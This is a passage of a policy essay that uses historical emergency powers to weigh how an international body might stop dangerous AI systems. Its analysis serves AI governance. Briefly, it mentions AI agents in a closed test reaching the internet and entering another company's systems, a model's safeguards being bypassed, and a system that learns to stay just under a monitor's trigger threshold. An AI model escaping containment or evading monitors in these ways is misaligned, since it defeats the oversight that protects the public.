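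The Secretary-General would have made the decision alone, after consulting the Assembly's president, affected countries, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. A platform would have lasted for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could have extended. The list of possible shocks included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, so a severe AI incident might have qualified. A platform's main purpose was to bring people together quickly and get them to commit money and help. It could not have ordered any government to do anything.

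Guterres wanted the platform to start "automatically", but also wanted to judge each case himself, using broad factors such as severity and reach. Hoffman (2024) reports in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* that some critics preferred fixed numerical thresholds so that politics could not influence the decision. Several countries of the Global South insisted on respect for sovereignty. Others feared a permanent emergency, or thought only shocks that hurt rich countries would count. Some argued that the Secretary-General could already convene such meetings and that the platform would only add bureaucratic hurdles.

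Hoffman follows the proposal through four drafts of the Pact for the Future, the agreement that world leaders were due to adopt that September. The January draft encouraged the Secretary-General to develop procedures and convene a platform when needed. By July, the text included "national ownership and consent" among its principles and ruled out interference with the Security Council. The August draft had the Secretary-General present the procedures for the members to consider, and changed his job from coordinating the whole UN system to promoting its coordination.

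The final text, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, does not include the platform. Under Action 54, states ask the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities". The German journalist Norbert Häring (2024), in *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact*, reported that the proposal had disappeared within days of the summit. He described it as a power to declare a global state of emergency, which overstates what was a right to call meetings. The follow-up has been modest. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials formed an internal task team and wrote a short paper in the first half of 2025, and planned to consult member states late that year.

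Guterres had convened a similar group without any standing authority in April 2022, when governments and agencies met to respond to rising food and energy prices. The General Assembly welcomed the group the following month. States seem to have objected less to a group that already existed than to his request for a general right to convene one. A specific emergency has visible victims and limited scope, whereas a standing power could apply to crises no government has foreseen. An AI authority that asked for open-ended emergency powers in advance would meet the same suspicion, but one that waited for an emergency to prove its usefulness might come too late.

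### When emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen studies what happens to powers that international organisations take during a crisis. He calls the outcome a ratchet if the powers become permanent and a rollback if opponents restrict them. His 2019 article follows the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001, WHO after SARS, and the European Union after its debt crisis. In all three, at least some of the exceptional powers lasted. WHO's members, for instance, wrote much of what Brundtland had done in 2003 into the 2005 regulations.

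He gives several reasons why ratchets are common. Organisations rarely take such powers unless their strongest members at least acquiesce, and those members then have little reason to give the powers up. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority also make the powers hard to repeal, and few courts can strike them down. These three cases were chosen to show that ratchets occur in very different organisations, so they do not measure how common ratchets are.

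Emergency powers are also sometimes rolled back. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of his book, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether supporters or opponents of the powers are more convincing about whether they are proportionate. Supporters tend to win if people still see the crisis as severe and the measures visibly worked without intruding much on individuals. Opponents do better once fear has faded and they can point to people whose rights have suffered.

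The Security Council is a good comparison because most of its permanent members wanted to keep both of the powers it took after 2001. One was to impose general laws against terrorism on every state. The fear of terrorism lasted, these laws intruded mainly on governments, and the Council passed more of them in 2004 and 2014. The other was to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists without giving them a way to challenge the decision. This harmed identifiable people, and in 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down European measures implementing the sanctions. The Council gradually accepted limits on this power. Expiry dates and reviews can set such limits from the start.

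WHO's experience also fits the theory. SARS was frightening and the response appeared to work, so the powers became permanent. H1N1 was milder than people had feared, so critics could call the measures excessive, and WHO had to accept new procedures and rules on conflicts of interest. According to *To tier or not to tier*, the reforms also separated national measures from the global phases of an influenza outbreak, which weakened the link that had made the 2009 announcement so consequential. The same article treats the new "pandemic emergency" as another ratchet, after COVID-19. If so, it binds only the countries that accepted it, which do not include the United States.

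Vabulas raises two problems with the theory. A power that survives a crisis may be a sensible reform, if the old rules had proved inadequate. A study of organisations that seized powers also misses those that failed to act when they should have, such as WHO, which took months to act on Ebola. She also wonders whether the consent of powerful states explains more than anyone's arguments do. The two Council cases are evidence against that, since the strongest states wanted to keep both powers but fully succeeded with only one.

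Applied to AI, the theory suggests that an official who stops a dangerous system in time will have trouble defending the decision. The public could watch SARS spread and then end, but if a stop prevents an attack, people see only the delayed ships and spoiled food. A correct stop could then look like an overreaction, and governments might take away the official's power to order one. The official's best protection would be evidence that outside engineers can check, such as logs of what the system was doing in the hours before the order.

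## Powers agreed in advance, with triggers and blocking votes

States can agree beforehand that a particular event will trigger a particular action, which goes ahead unless enough of them object. This is an alternative to voting in the middle of an emergency or trusting an official to decide everything.

Negotiators can separately set who may invoke such a pre-authorised power, what trigger allows it, what happens by default if the members then do nothing, how long the members have to object, and how many of them it takes to block the action. The thirty port states, for example, might let an official halt the port system if it opens accounts on computers outside the ports, and give themselves 12 hours to call off the halt by a three-quarters majority.

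### Votes that count silence as consent

A blocking vote counts members who have not yet answered as supporting a stop, whereas an ordinary vote counts them as opposing it. If every member answers, a blocking vote is equivalent to an ordinary vote with a different threshold. In a group of five, for example, requiring four votes to reject a stop gives the same result as requiring two votes to approve it.

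The five members in the earlier model need 24 hours on average to answer. If an official's order to stop a system stands unless four of them reject it within 12 hours, only about 39% of members will have answered by the deadline. They would wrongly call off a stop in a real emergency about once in 86,000 cases, whereas an ordinary majority vote missed 28% of real emergencies even with 28 hours to decide. But because so few answer in time, they would also call off a needless stop only 7% of the time, compared with 98% if they had unlimited time.

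Governments have combined the parts in very different ways:

| Power | Who may invoke it | Trigger | What happens by default | Time to object | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | any member state | concern that another member is breaking the treaty | inspectors go in | 12 hours | three-quarters of the Executive Council |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | any participant in the 2015 nuclear deal | its belief that Iran is seriously in breach | sanctions return | 30 days | a Security Council resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto |
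| EU bank resolution | the Single Resolution Board | a bank is failing or likely to fail, with no private rescue in sight | the plan takes effect once the Commission endorses it | 24 hours | the Commission, or a simple majority of governments if the Commission proposes it |
| Emergency oil sharing | the International Energy Agency's secretariat | a 7% shortfall in supply | members cut demand and share oil | a few days | a special majority of governments |
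| World Trade Organization rulings | a party to the dispute | a panel has ruled | the ruling becomes binding | up to 60 days | every member, including the winner |
| US nuclear weapons, from 1959 | certain senior commanders | an attack, with no time to reach the President | the commander decides | none | nobody |

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site under another member's control, and the other member must permit it. The request goes to the Executive Council, a group of 41 governments, and to the Director-General of the treaty's organisation, who must warn the inspected country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

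The Council has 12 hours to call off the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. They do not have to decide whether the accusation is true, and their discussions may not delay the inspectors. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. The inspection goes ahead if eleven members fail to vote against it, even if they are only waiting for instructions from home. If the accuser and the accused both have seats on the Council, nine others are enough, since neither can vote.

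The inspection is slower than the vote. A separate annex lets the inspected country dispute the boundaries of the site, and inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before they get inside. Including the 12 hours' warning, a government could have five days to remove evidence. The inspectors only establish facts, so if they find a violation, the Council still has to decide what to do.

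No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. Governments seldom explain why they haven't acted, but several reasons are plausible. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because they arrived too late, the accused country can claim innocence. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its spies. The accused could retaliate with a request of its own. Governments also have a gentler option, because under the treaty members should try consultation first whenever possible, with ten days for a reply. Finally, the first request would be a more dramatic accusation with each year that passes without one.

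Syria would have been an obvious case. A chemical attack hit the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, and a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. The rules allowed enough time to get inspectors into a suspected site before the bombing, but inspectors travelling under a different arrangement reached Damascus on 14 April and could not enter Douma for another week because of the security situation.

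The threat of an inspection did not deter Syria from cheating, though defenders of the procedure can argue that it has deterred others without leaving a record. The voting rule favours quick action about as much as any could, but it has made no difference because members must first be willing to start the process. An AI authority could avoid part of this problem by making inspections routine, so that asking to read a developer's logs would not amount to a public accusation.

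### The return of sanctions on Iran

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do that.

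The drafters therefore had the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted rather than on restoring them. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was in "significant non-performance". If the Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 30 days, the old sanctions came back. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) explains that this "snapback" was meant to prevent a veto from stopping the sanctions.

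According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the proposal failed without a veto. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) records that Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026, to leave more time for diplomacy. The Council rejected the delay on 26 September, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in London).

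The Council never voted on whether Iran had broken the deal. A participant's belief that it had was enough to trigger the process, so nobody could delay it by disputing the facts. But this also meant that France, the United Kingdom or the United States could both send the notification and veto the resolution. Because the veto protected the return of sanctions instead of blocking it, one of these governments could in principle have restored them against the wishes of the other fourteen members, which comes close to a right to act alone.

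The procedure also did nothing to make the Europeans act sooner, because the 30 days before sanctions returned began only when a government invoked the snapback. They had started the deal's dispute process in January 2020 but did not use the snapback until more than five and a half years later, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They had good reasons to wait, since negotiations might have succeeded and Iran had threatened to abandon its commitments if the sanctions returned.

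#### Russia and China refuse to accept the result

Russia and China said that the notification was invalid and that they would not treat the old sanctions as back in force. They accused the Europeans of breaking the deal themselves and of skipping required steps. Under the procedural argument, set out in a letter published by the United Nations (2025), a participant first had to refer its complaint to the deal's dispute process. The Europeans maintained that they had done so on 14 January 2020, according to a United Nations report (2025). On 18 October 2025, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

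Governments had already disputed who could use the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the US argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a right that it kept after leaving. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. Almost every other government continued to treat the sanctions as lifted, and the next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

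The same paragraphs produced different results in 2020 and 2025. Both times, the invoking governments said they had met the conditions and the sanctions were back. Hardly anyone believed them in 2020, but most of the Council did in 2025. The resolution did not name a court or official to decide whether an invocation was valid, so each government decided for itself. An AI agreement could avoid this by naming somebody to rule on that question within an hour or two, though a determined government could still reject the ruling.

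The veto mattered again in September 2026, when Russia and China blocked the US draft for a panel to monitor the sanctions. The 2015 drafters had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the arrangements for enforcing them.

### Banco Popular's last two days

The European Union has used a pre-authorised power much faster. When a large bank in the euro area is collapsing, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, can have it sold or restructured before customers lose access to their money, a process called resolution. The current law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows resolution only if the bank is failing or likely to fail, no private rescue or supervisory measure would save it in time, and resolution is in the public interest.

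The European Central Bank (ECB) normally decides whether a bank is failing. If it does not act, the Board can make the finding itself, but only after telling the ECB and waiting up to three days. The Board then sends its plan to the Commission, the EU's executive, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. The Council, where the member governments sit, can also object, but only if the Commission proposes it. The Commission must make any such proposal within the first 12 hours. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/228 of 14 July 2015 on the resolution procedure* (2016) requires both this proposal and a simple majority for the Council to object. No single government can veto a plan, even one for a bank in its own country.

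The Board first used the power in June 2017, on Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group. Gore's *Rushed Popular resolution casts long shadow over Europe's banks* (2019) reconstructs the bank run from interviews and confidential documents. The EU General Court's judgment in *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022) gives the times of events on the final night.

- **Monday 5 June, 8:33 a.m.** Popular asked the Bank of Spain for €1.9 billion in emergency cash. It received the money at 11:41, about half an hour before it would have collapsed.
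- **Monday, 3:32 p.m.** Popular raised its request to €9.5 billion. The ECB did not object, but the Bank of Spain cited incomplete paperwork and lent only another €1.9 billion the next day.
- **Tuesday 6 June.** Popular's directors concluded that the bank was likely to fail, and the ECB made the formal finding. Commission staff worked on the case from 5:30 p.m. and received a draft of the plan at 6:59.
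- **Wednesday 7 June, 12:33 a.m.** The Commission received another draft.
- **3:12 a.m.** Santander, the only bidder, offered €1 for the whole bank.
- **5:13 a.m.** The Board sent the Commission its final plan to accept the offer.
- **6:30 a.m.** The Commission endorsed the plan, half an hour before the markets opened.

The European Commission endorsed the plan 46 hours after the first request for cash, using only 77 minutes of the 24 hours it was allowed. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017) is barely a page long. Investors who had lost their money argued in court that nobody could have assessed such a plan in 77 minutes, and that the Commission had rubber-stamped it.

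The General Court disagreed, because the Commission had started work before 5:13. It had known about the bank's problems since 2 May, had met the Board daily since 30 May with access to all the documents, and had helped write the plan. But the judges agreed with the investors that approving the plan without assessing it would have unlawfully handed the Commission's discretion to an agency. In a related case in 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the Board's plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it.

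Under EU law, member governments can therefore stay silent, but the Commission has to take responsibility for the choice. A similar rule for AI would require somebody with political authority to follow a worrying system for weeks before it could be stopped. This would suit a training run or a faulty product but would be little use against an intrusion that nobody had noticed.

Acting this quickly left Deloitte's accountants about ten days to value the bank, and Gore reports that they called their own findings "highly uncertain". Their estimates ranged from minus €8.2 billion to €1.3 billion. Shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion in bonds lost everything they had invested, without a hearing beforehand. According to MLex's *Banco Popular shareholders’ effort to annul resolution dismissed by EU court* (2022), the court accepted that they had a right to be heard, but held that the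 need for speed and financial stability justified limiting it. By 2019 the affair had led to more than a hundred legal cases. In 2020 the Board decided that it owed the investors no compensation, relying on another valuation by Deloitte, whose independence the investors disputed.

The Single Resolution Board needs an endorsement to resolve a failing bank. It may decide against resolution without asking any other institution, according to a court ruling that the Board has welcomed. This difference may make sense for small banks, which ordinary insolvency law can handle. An AI authority with the same arrangement would have to justify every decision to stop a system to another body, but could let a dangerous system run without anyone's approval.

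### Oil shortages and trade rulings

Oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. If its secretariat finds that members have lost, or can expect to lose, 7% of their normal oil supply, they must reduce demand and share their available oil unless a special majority of governments votes against it within days. In 1979 the Iranian revolution cut supplies by less than the 7% threshold, yet panic buying more than doubled the price of oil. When members released emergency stocks in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, they used a more flexible procedure that relies on a joint decision.

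The World Trade Organization adopts a dispute ruling unless its members reject it by consensus, which would require even the winner to agree. This is almost the strongest default possible. Before 1995, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the losing country could block it. The new rule worked for more than twenty years. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body had too few judges to hear cases. Since then, a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

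As with the monitoring of sanctions on Iran, the opponents blocked a separate decision that the default depended on, so they did not have to overturn the default itself. The power to stop an AI system would also depend on other decisions, such as appointing the official who can order the stop and paying the engineers who check the evidence. If those decisions require consensus every year, one government can disable the power long before any emergency.

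### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

In all these cases somebody had at least a few hours to object. During the Cold War, the United States considered that a Soviet attack might leave no time at all, by killing the President or cutting him off from his forces. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in such an attack if the situation was clearly too urgent to wait for the President's decision. They received detailed instructions in 1959.

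The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to be usable when they give the order, and never to be used otherwise. Most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. Giving commanders authority in advance meant that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation. But an adviser warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. These made unauthorised use less likely, but a commander who did not receive the code in time could not fire.

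An authority that can stop AI systems has to strike the same balance between missing an emergency (a failure of "always") and ordering a needless or malicious stop (a failure of "never"). Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, so it makes sense to tolerate some risk that the weapons will not work when needed. A stop order is easier to reverse, so a council can accept more risk of a wrongful one. Corrections are closer to nuclear launches in how hard they are to undo, which is a strong reason to give officials advance authority over stops but not corrections.

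Cyber operations are a closer comparison. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter by Feaver and Kenneth Geers that takes its title from Eisenhower's instructions, examines advance authority in both nuclear and cyber operations. A cyberattack can be over before a political leader hears about it, which puts even more pressure on leaders to delegate than missiles did. But most cyberattacks do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, so waiting for an order is less likely to be fatal. The attacker is also harder to identify. A commander who disconnects her own network will mostly harm her own side if she is wrong, but if she strikes back at the computers the attack seems to come from, she may hit a hospital whose machines the attackers have taken over.

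For AI, this suggests giving the people closest to a system the widest advance authority to act within their own organisation. OpenAI's on-call staff could have halted their own test in June 2026 with little effect on anyone else. An order that shuts down ports in thirty countries needs a stricter trigger because it affects many more people.

Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for decades. Secrecy may have had military advantages, but it meant neither American voters nor the allies who would have suffered from a mistake could object to the arrangement. A multinational authority could not claim that its members had consented in advance to a power they did not know about.

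### Whether earlier consent is enough

The case for pre-authorised powers depends on whether consent given beforehand can replace consent at the time. There is a good argument that it can. A government that helped write a rule, and might have benefited from it, has a reason to accept the result when it loses, even if it disagrees with the particular decision.

The cases give this argument mixed support. Banco Popular is the clearest success, because Spain's own authorities carried out the sale on the day the plan took effect. But those authorities had also run the auction and proposed the buyer, so Spain was not being forced to do anything it opposed, and EU law already bound its courts and agencies. The case does not show what would have happened if the Spanish government had wanted to save the bank's shareholders.

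The trade system offers better evidence that prior consent can push a powerful government to act against its wishes. In November 2003, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that US steel tariffs broke its rules. President Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, after the European Union had threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. Prior consent mattered because it made the threatened retaliation lawful, and the EU could have carried it out without American cooperation. Port states could copy this by agreeing that, if a host state ignores a valid stop order for an AI system, they may all disconnect from that system without breaking their contracts.

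Consent also weakens over time. Russia and China voted for the snapback in 2015 and rejected its use ten years later. The United States helped design the trade courts and then disabled them, and it left the Iran deal after three years, under a new president. Each could say it had agreed to something different from what the institution later did. Sometimes this will be an excuse, but a government that accepted a power over the AI systems of 2026 might fairly object to its use on systems that do ten times as much of the country's work. States would therefore have to renew such an agreement far more often than once a decade.

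Prior consent can therefore replace a council vote and save the time voting would take. But it doesn't guarantee compliance, because a host state that controls the only off switch can still refuse to use it.

### Triggers for AI systems

Much of the later argument over a pre-authorised power is about whether its trigger has occurred. For AI, drafters could define the trigger as an event that instruments can record, such as an agent in a closed test contacting the internet or a system still running ten minutes after a shutdown command. Alternatively, they could use a phrase that requires judgement, such as "a serious risk of losing control".

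A recorded trigger would probably have worked better at OpenAI in 2026. A rule that halted any closed test after contact with the internet would have applied by 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff could have acted without first working out what the agents were doing, which they misjudged in June.

The Fable 5 dispute was mostly about severity, which is harder to measure. A trigger requiring only a bypass of the model's safeguards would also have applied to many other models. Drafters might instead require that the bypass give users an ability they cannot get from weaker models already on sale. Testers could check that within hours or days, as Anthropic later did, though they would still have to agree on which abilities to test.

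Measurable triggers have their own weaknesses. Large developers run their models billions of times, so a detector with one false alarm per million runs would produce a thousand false alarms per billion. If each one stopped a product in thirty countries, operators would soon disconnect the detector. Developers, or a capable system that knew the threshold, could also learn to stay just below it. For example, if the port system is halted for opening a hundred outside accounts in an hour, it can open ninety-nine. And if only the developer sees the logs, the council depends on the developer to report that the trigger has occurred.

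#### Who judges, and what follows

When a trigger does need judgement, drafters can settle in advance whose judgement counts. The ECB's finding that Banco Popular was failing involved a forecast, but it was clear that the ECB was the body to make it. A backup is useful if the chosen body hesitates, but the three-day wait in the EU's bank rules would have been too long for Popular, which ran out of money in two days. The snapback went further, since a participant only had to state its belief. That is the quickest way to avoid a dispute over facts, but it offers little protection against a government acting in bad faith.

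Another way to handle disputed facts is to start with an action that does little harm if the accusation is wrong. The chemical weapons treaty lets a single government that suspects a violation have inspectors sent, and no factory is lost unless the inspectors find something. An AI agreement could let any member demand that a developer preserve its logs and open them to outside engineers the same day. A brief halt of one training run might require a recorded event. Stopping a system that ports and hospitals rely on could also require a named official to find that the event is serious. Some emergencies will move faster than these steps, so the official should be able to skip the earlier ones.

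#### Emergencies that the drafters did not foresee

Precise triggers tend to describe the previous crisis. The oil importers of 1974 had just been through an embargo, so they based their trigger on lost barrels and overlooked panic over prices. The Single Resolution Board made a similar mistake with Banco Popular. Its December 2016 plan assumed the Board would rescue the bank by making investors absorb losses. Gore reports that the Board had prepared almost entirely for a bank with too little capital, not one running out of cash. The plan turned out to be useless, and the Board sold the bank instead.

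It could do so because the law listed several permitted actions without tying each to a particular cause. A trigger for AI would also last longer if it described the harm, such as a system acting on computers it has no permission to use, rather than how the system got there. In 2026, a rule against agents exploiting email servers would have missed agents that went through a store of software packages.

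Broad triggers give more room for abuse, as the vague mandate in the Congo showed. The risk is smaller if the permitted action is narrow and easy to reverse. States could reasonably let an official pause any system for a few hours on a loosely worded suspicion, but they would be unwise to let her retrain one on the same grounds. If an emergency fit no trigger, members would still need an ordinary vote, with its delays, so the developer and the host state would have to be free to act in the meantime.

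## Limits on an emergency power: scope, expiry and review

Governments that let an official act before they vote will want to know what the official may not do and when the power ends. Constitutional lawyers have long asked the same questions about presidents and prime ministers, and many begin with the Roman Republic.

### The Roman dictator

Two consuls shared Rome's highest office for a year, and each could veto the other. In a crisis, usually military, the Senate could ask them to name a dictator, who took command for at most six months. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) treats this office as a model for emergency powers. Others appointed the dictator, his term had a fixed end, and his job was to restore the constitution, so he could not change it.

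*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) explains that a Roman consul could not name himself dictator, so asking for a dictator meant handing his own power to somebody else, and he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The Senate also kept control of the money, and the dictator could not start a war of conquest. By Ackerman's count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none held office for more than six months.

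Historians disagree about what restrained Roman dictators. According to van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, it was informal restraints rather than formal law. ACOUP's *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022) likewise infers the rules from what eighty-odd dictators did, because Romans understood their constitution as doing things the way they had always done them. New Rambler Review's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* describes a book by Benjamin Straumann, which holds that the dictatorship was subject to law. If custom was the main restraint, a treaty that copies the six-month limit leaves out the more important part. Rival governments setting up an AI authority would have no such customs to rely on.

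After 202 BC, the Romans stopped appointing dictators for 120 years. *Dictatorship* (1926), by Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, describes what replaced the office. From 133 BC, the Senate called on the consuls to protect the state against opponents at home, and the consuls believed this freed them from legal restrictions. In 82 BC, a special law made the general Sulla dictator, with no end date, to settle the constitution. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. Less limited powers replaced the limited office after it fell out of use, which is a reason to write an emergency power down before anybody needs it.

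### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, wanted similar checks for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. He saw no sense in replacing an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator, so he relied on the legislature to restrain the government. The government could act alone for up to one week, or up to two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority approved it for another two or three months. A further two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the next 70%, and every later one 80%. After six or seven months, just over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency.

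A government that will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use its powers sparingly from the start. Legislators who supported the emergency in the first weeks can vote against it later without looking weak. If an emergency lapses, Ackerman would lower the majority needed to declare a new one only gradually, on the same timetable, so a government can't start again at 51% the next day.

South Africa has a shorter version of this scheme. A simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, and every further extension needs 60%. Ackerman welcomed the rule but thought it too weak, because the governing party then held 266 of 400 seats and could reach 60% on its own. He thought Poland's rule was too strict, because it allows 90 days and a single extension of 60 days, after which the emergency ends even if the danger continues.

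Some lawyers would rather have no emergency rules. Ackerman concedes that officials may declare emergencies over moderate crises simply because the procedure exists. Two of his colleagues, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, had suggested that officials should openly break the law in a real emergency and let the public judge them afterwards. Ackerman replied that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may not stop. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) responded to him in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, wary of all talk of leaving the Constitution behind in a crisis. A country without emergency rules can still fall back on its police, courts and ordinary laws, but an international AI authority would have only the powers its members had given it.

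### What the official may do, and who watches her

Sulla's title suggests that the official should have the power to stop an AI system but not to correct it. The drafters also need to consider restarts, because an official who can keep the port system switched off until its developer retrains it to her liking can, in effect, correct it. The shutdown order should therefore name the fault, and she should not be able to set restart conditions unrelated to it.

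The rule that a consul could not appoint himself is harder to copy. A state gains from an AI emergency if its companies compete with the one being stopped. The chemical weapons treaty bars the accuser and the accused from voting on an inspection, and an AI council could extend this bar to any state that hosts a direct competitor. But those states also have most of the engineers who understand the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let those states see the files and speak, but not vote. This might remove three or four votes from a council of thirty, but it could leave almost no voters in a council of five.

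Members also need to see why she acted. Anthropic complained that the US order against Fable 5 gave no details of the danger. But the full evidence should not be published, because a complete account of how to get around a model's safeguards would show others how to do it, and a developer's logs contain trade secrets. Ackerman faced the same problem with secret information about terrorists. He proposed giving opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, with complete and immediate access to documents, and letting those committees decide how much to pass on. The opposition would nominate three candidates for the chair, and the governing party would choose one of them.

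For AI, the governments that voted against a stop could choose most of a small panel of engineers, who would read the logs within a day or so and report before every vote to continue the stop. Because most of the panel would be doubters, its agreement that the danger was real would be credible. But the host state would probably put its own people on the panel, and they would learn what the authority's instruments can and cannot detect.

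Ackerman would pay everyone whom the police detain by mistake, and would take the money from the security agencies' own budgets to give them a reason to sort out the innocent quickly. That is the wrong incentive for officials who are already cautious. WHO failed to act over Ebola in 2014, and an AI official who had to pay for every needless stop out of her own budget would hesitate even more. A common fund paid for by all members would avoid this. Ackerman's proposal to pay all detainees immediately, and then try to recover the money from those whom a court later finds guilty, fits better. A fund could likewise pay ports and hospitals within weeks, and recover the money from the developer if its system was at fault. States should settle the amounts beforehand, because victims who have to ask afterwards may wait a long time. Japanese Americans whom the US government had interned during the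 Second World War received $20,000 each under a law of 1988.

Ackerman doubts that judges should second-guess the first declaration of an emergency, since a country reeling from an attack can't wait for a proper hearing. He would have them decide later whether the emergency has legally ended, which is a simpler question. An inquest with an opposition majority would then report on the whole episode within a year. An AI agreement could give the judges' task to whoever rules on whether an emergency power was validly invoked, and leave an inquest to judge whether the stop was wise.

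### When one veto makes a stop permanent

An expiry date is a weak limit if the person who holds the power can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency stayed in force.

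The international lawyer David Caron found the same problem in the UN Security Council and called it the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). The ordinary veto prevents the Council from acting. But once the Council has imposed a measure with no end date, lifting it requires a new decision, which any permanent member can block.

His main example was Iraq. The Council imposed a trade embargo with almost unanimous support on 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and gave it no end date. After the war, Resolution 687 provided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. During the 1990s, France, Russia and China came to favour easing the sanctions, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The embargo lasted until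 May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government. In 2004, American investigators reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq was largely to blame for the doubts about its disarmament, because it had hidden records and obstructed inspectors.

A reverse veto also makes disobedience more likely. In June 1998, the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the UN's ban on flights to Libya unless the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to a trial of the Lockerbie bombing suspects in a neutral country. The two governments agreed in August. Countries that see no lawful way to end a council's stop order may likewise start to ignore it.

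Since 2000, the Security Council has put end dates on some sanctions, including a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. An end date prevents the reverse veto, in which a permanent member keeps sanctions in force by blocking their removal. But it also lets a permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the UN observer mission in Georgia in June 2009. As long as any single member can veto, changing the default only changes whether the veto favours those who want to keep a measure or those who want to end it.

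### Three ways out

Caron's remedy was to have the resolution that creates a measure set a different voting rule for ending it, so that no single state could keep it in force. The table shows the effect of such a rule in the earlier model of five governments, with the same error rates. In the middle column, the host state always votes to let its system run. In the last column, a rival always votes to keep the system off.

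| Rule for ending a stop | Needed stop survives the vote, with a stubborn host state | Needless stop ends, with a hostile rival |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless all five renew it | 0% | almost 100% |
| It continues unless all five lift it | almost 100% | 0% |
| It lapses unless three renew it | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| It lapses unless four renew it | 65.6% | almost 100% |

Renewal by majority vote works well when one government on either side is obstructive, but every vote is another chance to make a mistake. If the council votes weekly and the host state always refuses, a needed stop has a 58% chance of lasting through ten votes. Real governments mostly repeat their previous vote, so the decline would be slower, but weekly votes are still a poor choice for a fault that takes months to repair. Canada requires a vote every 30 days to continue an emergency over public order, and a draft AI agreement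 also contains a 30-day rule.

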